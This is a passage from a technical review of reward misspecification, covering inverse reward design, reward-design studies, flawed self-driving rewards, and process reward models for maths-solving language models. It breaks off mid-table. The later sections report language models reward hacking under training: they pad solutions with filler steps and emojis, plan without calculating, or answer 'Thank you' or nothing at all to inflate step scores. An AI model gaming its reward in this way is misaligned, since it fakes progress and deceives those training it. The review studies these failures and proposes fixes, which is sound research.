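In the remaining two conditions, the robot observed each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no direct indicator of the terrain itself. The simulated designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and did not account for the possibility of lava. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear formula for these values to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the values to the labels.

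The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot, and with the fitted formula they did about as well as in the two simpler conditions. Only three terrains constrain the formula's 50 weights, so many sets of weights assign the same rewards to dirt, grass and target but different rewards to lava. The worst-case planner therefore still avoids lava.

All the robots did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so it gives each lava cell one of its three familiar labels. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier labels each at random, there is an 87 per cent chance that it labels at least one as a target, and the literal robot then heads for that cell. The IRD robot looks for a linear reward on the 50 numbers that would explain the training behaviour, but that behaviour came from a reward on labels, which are not a linear function of the numbers. The robot therefore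 has to find a linear reward that fits the behaviour at all, as well as work out how uncertain that reward is.

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared ways of planning for the worst case. Taking the worst reward separately at each time step protected the robot much better than taking it once for the whole path. They suggest this is because the robot has only a limited sample of rewards from the posterior. Suppose there are two unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward has an independent one in ten chance of heavily penalising each of them. With 50 samples, there is about a 99 per cent chance that each terrain has at least one sample that penalises it, which is all the step-by-step planner needs. The whole-path planner needs a single sample that penalises both, and the chance of that is only about 40 per cent. The step-by-step planner's advantage may therefore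 be due more to the small sample than to greater caution.

Of the reference points for measuring reward, the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps still had paths similar to those in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The results are encouraging but narrow. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, because the measure counted only entries into lava. The researchers also chose the planner by trying the options on two of the four conditions they later reported. In the two simpler conditions, they drew the written reward at random, so the experiment did not test whether designers behave as the model assumes.

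Besides the limits already described (linear rewards, independent errors and the avoidance of good surprises), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning during inference takes a lot of computation, which makes the method slow in anything larger than a small grid.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A finished reward shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training, but not how she ranks the alternatives. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the designer choose from small sets of rewards. In their flight example, one reward would lead an agent to buy the 6-dollar flight, and another would lead it to buy an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the second shows that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. After each answer, the program uses IRD to update its estimate of what she wants, then selects the next question based on how much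 information the answer is expected to provide.

Comparisons can reveal far more than a single choice. A perfectly consistent designer has ten possible answers when she picks the best of ten rewards, but 3,628,800 possible rankings when she compares them in pairs until she has ranked all ten.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid called Chilly World, where the agent should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. They measured *regret*, the true reward an agent loses by not behaving as well as possible, in 100 new environments. Small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and carefully chosen questions lowered it further.

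They also tested a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, though she still answered questions about linear rewards. An agent that allowed for interactions could learn them from her answers. An agent that wrongly assumed a linear true reward became confident but still had high regret in new environments. So low uncertainty in the posterior isn't evidence that the inference has worked.

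A computer simulated all the answers, using the same designer model and $\beta$ of 0.5 that the inference assumed. The test therefore shows how much the questions help if the model is right. The questions would not have helped with lava, since they too concern only behaviour in the training environment.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A designer who wants one reward to work everywhere often fixes the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each environment and leave the robot to combine them. If $\tilde w_i$ is the reward written for environment $\tilde M_i$, the posterior is

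$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

Each factor is the designer model from IRD. Multiplying them assumes that, given what the designer wants, the rewards she writes for different environments are independent. The robot then plans with the average reward under the posterior, not for the worst case.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Thirty people adjusted sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds. Another 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. People also found it easier. In the grid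 worlds, their average rating for speed and ease was 5.49 for separate design and 2.35 for joint design.

Separate design came with Bayesian inference, which joint design normally lacks, and this complicates the comparison. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied IRD to the jointly written rewards. In the grid worlds this reduced the regret from joint design, though separate design still did better. The reduction is some of the best evidence for the designer model, because people had set the rewards. If those rewards had carried no information of the kind assumed in the model, the inference should not have helped.

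But the participants had an unusually easy task. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take, and they only had to find weights that reproduced it. Designers normally also have to decide what good behaviour is. The features were fixed in advance too, so participants could not forget to include one.

Three further studies, each with 80 people, examined when separate design helps. On average it took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

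In difficult environments, where few rewards produced the desired path, people took longer to find one that did, but regret in new environments was lower. A reward that works where most others fail gives more information about what the designer wants.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to use several environments. Combining two sources of evidence about a reward reduces ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Within one environment, most kinds of evidence seem to leave similar ambiguity. Evidence from a second environment can rule out reward functions that no amount of further evidence from the first would.

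### When two rewards conflict

Multiplying probabilities from different sources of reward information can go badly wrong if one source is misleading. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers what she wants from her words and another from her past choices, and each may assign a high probability to its answer.

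Suppose the only other possibility is that she wants pasta. The first method gives toast a probability of 94.9 per cent, cake 0.1 and pasta 5. The second swaps the figures for toast and cake. If the robot multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them, pasta's probability becomes 57 per cent, although each method gave it only 5 per cent.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose *multitask inverse reward design* (MIRD), which takes two rewards and looks for others that would lead to behaviour between the two. It simulates paths, some from an agent following one reward and the rest from an agent following the other, and then finds a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions of the two kinds of path produces a distribution over rewards.

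They prove that following any reward in this distribution is no worse, under the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards. The average features it leads to are a weighted average of those the two originals lead to, so its true return must lie between theirs. The guarantee is modest because both originals may be bad.

The experiments used a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. Pasta uses flour directly, while cake and toast both require dough. One reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, because an agent following either reward would have made cake or toast. A variant that lets each weight come from either reward kept the flour, because it allowed for both large weights being mistakes, which would leave pasta as the best choice.

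Which robot did better depends on how the rewards were wrong. If at least one reward leads to the right behaviour, keeping the flour is needlessly cautious. If each has an error in a different weight, making dough rules out the best option. If both contain the same error, MIRD keeps it, because it preserves any behaviour that both rewards lead to. These were small experiments with mostly hand-chosen rewards, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show which errors people make.

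### Finding environments where the reward fails

Designers usually revise a reward when they happen on a situation where it fails. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot look for such situations during development. It uses IRD to keep a posterior over true rewards and picks the environment in which the designer's next reward should tell it most:

$$\mathbb{I}[w; M] = \mathbb{H}[w \mid \text{rewards so far}] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{H}[w \mid \text{rewards so far and the reward for } M]\big].$$

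Here $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two candidates for the true reward are equally likely and the same behaviour is optimal under both in an environment, the designer's reward for that environment gives no information about which is right. If the optimal behaviours differ, it can give up to one bit, which is enough to decide between them.

In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 possible arrangements for development and 91,000 for testing, too many for a designer to go through by hand. In each round, the robot considered 64 candidates using 500 sampled rewards, which took about four minutes.

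With simulated designers, this method reduced regret faster than picking arrangements at random or picking those with the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful arrangements looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars. He and Dragan made their simulated designers much less reliable than the inference assumed, with a $\beta$ of at most 0.1 instead of 1. The method can therefore tolerate some overestimation of a designer's competence, at least when the designer's mistakes are random.

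He and Dragan then tried the method with 14 robotics experts from their institution, who designed rewards for the driving they preferred. Nobody could write down a true reward for these experts, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, which covered matters such as collisions, speed and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the robot's help led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged that the arrangements the robot proposed were more likely to expose bad behaviour than the crowded ones. Some of that behaviour, such as narrowly missing another vehicle, broke none of the seven rules.

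This approach can reveal a forgotten feature. The designer can then add it and have the robot reinterpret all her earlier rewards. But the robot can propose only what the simulator can generate. If nobody has put lava or a flooded road into the simulator, the designer will not see it before the robot meets it. He and Dragan likewise say that the development environments should cover everything the robot may face.

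### What published rewards show

Volunteers setting rewards with sliders may not behave like engineers who have months to tune them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They chose ten for closer study and corresponded with the researchers who had written the rewards.

In one test, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

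Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 30 points and staying parked earns nothing, so a car that maximises this reward would set out even if it were certain to crash there.

The other two rewards passed this test but tolerated far too much risk. If the penalty in the example were 100 instead of 20, the crash would score −50 and a completed trip 100. Driving would then be as good as staying parked if one trip in three succeeded, which works out at one collision per 100 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published rewards. All of them accepted more collisions per kilometre than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine came from a racing game,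 where real safety standards don't apply.)

These results are still consistent with the idea that designers are nearly optimal, because the model assumes only that the reward leads to good behaviour in training. A car that has learned to finish its trips safely will do so whether the penalty is 20 or 20,000, because finishing scores best either way. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the behaviour of the trained cars, and they suspect that the designers had already noticed any and revised the reward.

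IRD is meant to handle this kind of mistake. A robot that used it would treat the size of the penalty as uncertain. On an icy day, when the robot could no longer count on finishing, a worst-case planner might stay parked, while one that took the penalty literally might drive off.

### Mistakes that experts repeat

The evidence fits the assumption of independent errors less well. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications included shaping in their rewards, and two more arguably did. The designers had rewarded cars for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. This behaviour is often good, but a car may need to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied ten publications closely, including eight of the 13, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the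 shaping was safe. The designers worked separately but made similar choices, so they probably share a habit.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically considered each combination of state and action by itself and rewarded it according to how good it seemed. But an agent maximises its total reward over time, and sensible rewards for individual states can together specify the wrong task.

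*Hungry-Thirsty*, a standard test task for which practitioners have struggled to write good rewards, shows how this can happen. As *LiveTune* (2023) describes it, food and water lie in different corners of a four-by-four grid. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

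A designer might give 1 point for a step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. This ranking of states looks reasonable. To simplify, suppose that thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink and that food and water are in opposite corners, six steps apart. The agent drinks, walks six steps for 3 points, eats for four steps for 4 points, and walks six steps back for 0 points, which totals 7 points in 16 steps. If it stays by the water and never eats, it earns 8 points in the same time.

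If the food and water are three steps apart, the round trip earns 8.5 points in 13 steps, while staying put earns 6.5 in the same time, so the same reward works. *LiveTune* also mentions that poor rewards in this task often come from wrong assumptions about where the food and water are relative to each other. If a designer had tested the reward only with food and water in adjacent corners, IRD could correctly interpret it as evidence about worlds with that layout.

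But if she tests opposite corners, judges the reward by its values for single states, and keeps it, IRD infers that she probably doesn't mind if the agent goes hungry. With Ratner and colleagues' formula, rewards for several such grids would make the robot more confident in this mistaken inference, as with the loops in the corridor.

Muslimani and colleagues tried to make such mistakes easier to notice in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how closely a reward function's ranking of sample behaviours matches a person's. In Hungry-Thirsty, a reward function that ranks staying by the water above eating would score badly with someone who prefers the agent to eat.

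Eleven people took part in their study, choosing between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty with and without the measure. With the measure, they chose a reward that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often and reported a workload about 1.5 times lower, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it. The sample was small, and the participants chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own. Even so, the improvement suggests that people who see only the reward often do not choose the best one available. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had people tune rewards themselves in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, and concluded that the measure can support manual design.

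Comparing whole paths helps counter the habit of judging single states, but it still requires good examples. If no behaviour is sampled from layouts with food and water in opposite corners, a reward that fails in those layouts can still score highly.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

Eight of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had chosen a reward, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until the agent behaved satisfactorily. Their final rewards therefore depended on the algorithm they used and on how long they trained each test agent. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the test agents, which would give it more time to find behaviour that no test agent had discovered.

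Booth and colleagues tested directly for this dependence in computational experiments and confirmed that a reward can be overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well for one learner and poorly for another. They also observed experts writing rewards and found evidence of the same overfitting in those rewards.

Collision penalties show why a designer might do this on purpose. In the 100-kilometre example, suppose a beginner crashes halfway on nine trips out of ten. With any penalty above about 61 points, it would score higher by staying parked, and it might never learn to drive. A car that crashes on one trip in a thousand would still drive with a penalty of 99,000. A designer who wants the beginner to keep practising has to choose a small penalty, however bad she thinks a collision is. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or keeping the true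 penalty separate and raising the one used in training as the car improves.

In their own experiments, researchers sometimes have to guard against rewards that suit only one algorithm. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) tried to do so by having non-experts write rewards for a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. The non-experts repeatedly trained an agent, watched videos of it and revised the reward. The resulting rewards resembled the task's original, heavily engineered one but weighted its terms differently. A training method called HEPO could still use them to improve performance, so a better learner can make up for some faults in a reward.

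The small collision penalty does little harm to IRD, because a competent car drives safely in training whether the penalty is small or large. But IRD draws wrong inferences from rewards that worked only because the designer's agent was too weak to exploit them, unless it simulates how that agent learned, with the same algorithm, settings and training time. The same problem arises with the robot that looks one move ahead. He and Dragan say that running reinforcement learning inside the inference is intractable if done naively, and they leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

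## Language models trained on summed step scores

Developers also fit a process reward model (PRM) to one learner and apply it to another when they train it on solutions from one language model, then use its scores to train a model that changes throughout the run. The simplest way to use the scores is to sum them over each solution. In two sets of experiments on maths problems, models trained this way ended up worse than before training, and the summing was as much a cause as the scores themselves.

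### Where the scores come from

Training a PRM requires many solutions with a label on each step. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe labels from people and from automatic continuations. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether each step was correct, which produced the PRM800K dataset. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used that dataset to turn a language model into a PRM. They replaced the model's last layer, which normally chooses the next token, with one that outputs a number, and trained it to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

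Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd*, another paper from 2023, replaced them with automatic scores. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. In the shirt-price problem, if six of eight continuations from $3 \times 12 = 36$ end in 27, that step scores 0.75. If only one of eight continuations from the false line $36 / 4 = 8$ ends in 27, that line scores 0.125.

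Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a more lenient rule. They sampled eight continuations of each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each continuation has a 25 per cent chance of success, the step is labelled correct 90 per cent of the time, and if the chance is only 10 per cent, it is still labelled correct 57 per cent of the time.

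Counting continuations measures whether the model can still finish the solution, not whether the step helped. A line that reads "Step done" after a sound calculation leaves the rest of the problem as easy as it was, so it should earn about the same label as the calculation. Even a PRM that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore give credit to padding. Yang and colleagues also mention that later researchers found labels from continuations were often worse than human ones, and proposed a filter that combines the two.

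### From ranking answers to training on scores

Researchers originally argued for scoring steps because it catches answers that are right by luck and locates errors, as in the shirt-price problem. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues were working with feedback on both answers and steps for maths word problems. PRMs then proved useful for choosing among finished answers. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 1,024 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer the PRM ranked highest 62.6 per cent.

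Ranking puts limited optimization pressure on a scorer. The DeepSeek model had not been trained on the PRM's scores, so an answer that exploited the PRM could appear among the 1,024 only by chance. Training on the scores makes such answers more common each time the model produces one.

### Forty filler steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths questions with known answers. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the reward for a solution with $K$ steps was

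$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + 5c,$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, at most 1, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, in per cent, when the model always picks its most probable next token and when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
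| Success and a learned score for the whole answer | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success and normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success and normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success and step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success and step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

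Adding raw step scores to the reward cut the original model's accuracy by more than half after one epoch (a single pass through the training questions). Its solutions grew longer and had more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula", which the PRM scored at 0.96 and 0.94. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The response earned a return of 146.42, while a genuine solution in ten perfect steps would have earned 15.

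The PRM gave the one-word steps and the emoji scores between 0.12 and 0.20 out of 1, which is close to a rejection. But any positive score raises a sum, so eighty steps at 0.12 add 9.6.

Suppose a good solution has five steps that score 0.9 each and earns a success reward of 5 for the right answer. Its return is $5 \times 0.9 + 5 = 9.5$. Forty filler steps that score 0.5 each return 20 without the right answer. If the success reward were larger, the model could still get a higher return by writing more filler, as long as its length limit allowed it.

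Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. *Clip* replaces each score $r_k$ with $\min(r_k - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a chosen threshold, so no step's reward is ever positive. *Delta* gives step $k$ the reward $r_k - r_{k+1}$, its own score minus the next step's. The last step gets no step reward, because the success reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The next table shows the results of both repairs on the example, along with Cheng and colleagues' proposal to judge a solution by its lowest step score. The last column is for the good solution with the forty filler steps added just before its answer.

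| Rule | Good solution | Filler only | Good solution with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.5 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | 5 | −16 | −11 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest score, no success reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three repairs score the good solution above pure filler. Adding filler to an otherwise good solution doesn't change its score under Delta but lowers it under the other two.

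Two older remedies did less well in Gao and colleagues' tests on artificially padded solutions. One averages the step scores instead of summing them. If three steps each score 0.8 and a final sentence scores 0.98, the average is 0.845, and repeating the final sentence ten more times raises it to 0.94. The other subtracts a penalty for each step, but it also favoured the padded solution once there was enough repetition.

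### What the repairs keep of the shaping theorem

Delta's differences cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, and the step rewards for a whole solution add up to

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

Since a score can't exceed 1, adding filler can no longer raise the total without limit. But the model can influence $r_1$ because it writes the first step, whereas in true shaping the remaining term depends only on the prompt.

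Suppose a right answer is worth 5. One opening scores 0.95 and leads to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and another scores 0.3 and does so 70 per cent of the time. Their expected returns are $0.95 + 3 = 3.95$ and $0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8$, so the model learns the less accurate opening. Because scores range from 0 to 1, a higher score can outweigh at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

The later steps are affected too. If the potential were zero for the prompt and the finished text, and minus the latest score for an unfinished solution, shaping would give step $k$ a reward of $r_{k-1} - r_k$. The rewards from step $k$ onwards would then add up to $r_{k-1}$, which the model can no longer change when it writes step $k$. Delta drops the first of these rewards and gives each of the others one step earlier, so the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $r_k$, the score of the step the model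 is about to write.

Gao and colleagues show that under Delta, the return that trains each step is that step's own score plus the reward for success. Reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards from that point on, and $r_k$ is subtracted one step earlier, so the subtraction doesn't reduce step $k$'s return. Each step's score therefore affects only that step's return, while the reward for success counts toward the return of every step.

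Delta alone leaves a small incentive to add filler steps. By the same formula, a solution with a filler step scored 0.5 before the right answer gets 5.5, while one that gives the answer at once gets 5. If Clip is applied first, with a threshold of 0.9, the solution with the filler step gets 4.6. This may be why combining Clip and Delta worked best, although Gao and colleagues report that training was also stable with Delta alone.

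Clip isn't potential-based, and it can penalise long solutions, which lose a little reward at every step that scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, ten steps at 0.85 lose 0.5 in total. A model with less than a 10 per cent chance of solving such a problem would get more reward on average by giving a short wrong answer whose steps all score 0.9.

The repairs prevented the collapse but added little accuracy. Clip and Delta together raised the small model's score by 6.54 points over the original, but success reward alone raised it by 5.68. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with success reward alone, and by 0.36 on average. These figures are for answers generated by always choosing the most probable token. The gains were larger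 with sampling, between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues started from a mismatch. Researchers who use a PRM to rank finished solutions typically rank them by their lowest step score, since one false step can ruin a proof, but researchers who train on a PRM add the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well. If step $w$ has the lowest score of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

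$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

The method assigns blame to the steps up to the worst one, since they led to it, and gives no credit to later steps. In practice, it approximates this by weighting each score $r$ by $\exp(-r/T)$ and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. With $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest scores.

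One of their examples shows how summing step scores teaches the model to plan more and calculate less. A response has three steps that plan the solution, followed by six that carry it out, some of them incorrect. This PRM gives the incorrect steps negative scores. With summed scores, the returns of the three planning steps are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps have negative returns. Even the first working step, which scored 0.90, has a return of −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. When the lowest scores dominate instead, all nine steps become less likely, the first incorrect one most of all.

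With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about training step 25, both with the PRM alone and with verifiable rewards added. By step 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent. Some models learned to describe how they would solve a problem and list a few identities to apply, without ever putting in the numbers.

Gao and colleagues labelled steps by continuations, while Cheng and colleagues used human labels, so the failure isn't limited to one way of making a PRM. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was also a competent scorer. It got 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, which was slightly above the best result that the benchmark's creators had reported. Mistaken rewards from step scorers matter more when a model trains against them for longer.

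When the lowest step score replaced the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for verifiable rewards alone. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. This is the best evidence in these experiments that dense rewards speed up learning, though it leaves out the cost of the human labels.

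At about training step 270, the PRM-only run failed as well. The step scores rose while the share of correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not reward, fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. An extra step can never raise the minimum score, so using the minimum removes the incentive to write filler but creates an incentive to write less. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every PRM-only experiment and call it inevitable with this kind of PRM.

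A related failure came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from a response's score to compare it with other responses. One version penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps, making a whole solution count as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

The best model was trained with known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and step scores for the rest. It averaged 53.3 across five tests, and training was about as stable as with verifiable rewards alone. Most of its 5-point lead over verifiable rewards comes from one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. Its average lead on the other four tests is 0.6 points. The same mixture also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other base models, with gains spread over more of the tests, so some advantage seems real.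 All these scores come from the best version saved during each run.

Even when training includes a few known answers, step scores can still cause collapse if they are weighted too heavily. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the mixed setup, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed at step 365. They traced this to long, repetitive responses that happened to end in the right answer, which the answer checker accepted and the PRM failed to penalise. The first of these appeared at step 361, about five updates before the collapse was complete. Giving such responses no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

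### Should one step get credit for another?

When step scores are summed, a model benefits from a step that allows more scored steps later. Several methods change what is scored or how many later scores count toward a step's credit. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argued in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) for rewarding progress, and a natural measure of progress is the change in the chance of finishing correctly. A step that raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.2. If the chance is estimated accurately, filler steps that leave it unchanged earn nothing, no matter how many the model adds.

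How these changes affect the best policy depends on whether training adds them up or applies each one only to its own step. When they are added up, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final estimate minus the estimate for the prompt. If the developer sets the final estimate to zero, this is potential-based shaping and doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the final estimate is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the sum just gives success more weight. But if the final estimate is the PRM's own last score, the model can earn reward by ending on something the PRM overrates.

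When each step gets only its own progress, the estimates don't cancel, so errors in them can change which step scores best. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 before a choice between two steps. The first step raises the estimate to 0.7, which is correct. The second lowers it to 0.4, but that estimate comes from an older version of the model, and the current version would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Progress plus success gives the first step $0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9$ and the second $-0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7$, so training favours the worse step. With summed progress and a final estimate of zero, the totals are $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ and $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so training favours the better step.

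MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from 2025, stops credit from passing between steps, so the agent learns to choose each step for that step's reward alone. A robot trained this way in the two-step corridor would not shuttle for the plain bonus, because stepping back earns no reward itself.

Without credit from later steps, the model can't learn from later results that an unpromising step was useful, so whoever scores the step has to recognise its value in advance. Removing this credit also doesn't correct badly chosen scores. If a filler step scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that can't solve the problem still gets a higher score at each step by adding filler than by answering. Negative scores for useless steps, as under Clip, would remove that incentive.

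*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the source of the step scores, deriving them from a model trained on outcomes, so nobody has to label steps. Cheng and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still rely heavily on verifiable rewards. In their comparison, a published PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9 on the five benchmarks, close to the 48.3 they got from verifiable rewards alone. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PRIME's step scores.

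### A step reward built for one problem

All these methods use imperfect scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a good step reward could help by designing one for a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117.

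They chose five milestones in the solution, such as setting up a correct factorisation and subtracting the solution counted twice. A larger language model read each finished solution and checked which milestones it had reached. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the right answer was worth 1. The values rose to reward a model for continuing past the early milestones. Each milestone counted only once, like a bonus for only the first visit to each position in the corridor. A solution that repeated itself without reaching the answer lost 0.3.

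Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training. Training with a reward for the answer alone raised this to 10.2 per cent, while training with the milestones raised it to 92.2 per cent. The milestones let training reinforce partly correct attempts when fully correct ones were rare. Clay and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning can only make a language model's existing solutions more frequent. But the model already solved the problem occasionally. When the researchers asked another model for a film quotation it had never produced in testing, a graded reward for near misses did not help.

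The experiment was much easier than ordinary training because Clay and colleagues knew the solution when they wrote the reward and tested the model on the problem it had trained on. They also ran the experiment on a copy of the model that they had first trained to avoid the right answer. With the milestones, this copy's average reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as partial relearning. But 0.6 is also the total for all five milestones without the answer, so even this carefully built reward could rise substantially without a single success.

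### Steps that a proof checker verifies

Formal proofs allow something closer to a perfect step scorer across many problems. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language as sequences of commands called tactics. It reports whether the whole proof is valid and which tactics contain errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports as rewards, without a PRM.

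Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with that error and all later tactics score −0.1. Training compares these scores with the model's average success on the theorem and adds the result only to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines what follows. A separate reward for the whole proof applies to every token.

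Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean on 10,000 theorems. The table shows the percentage of test theorems proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
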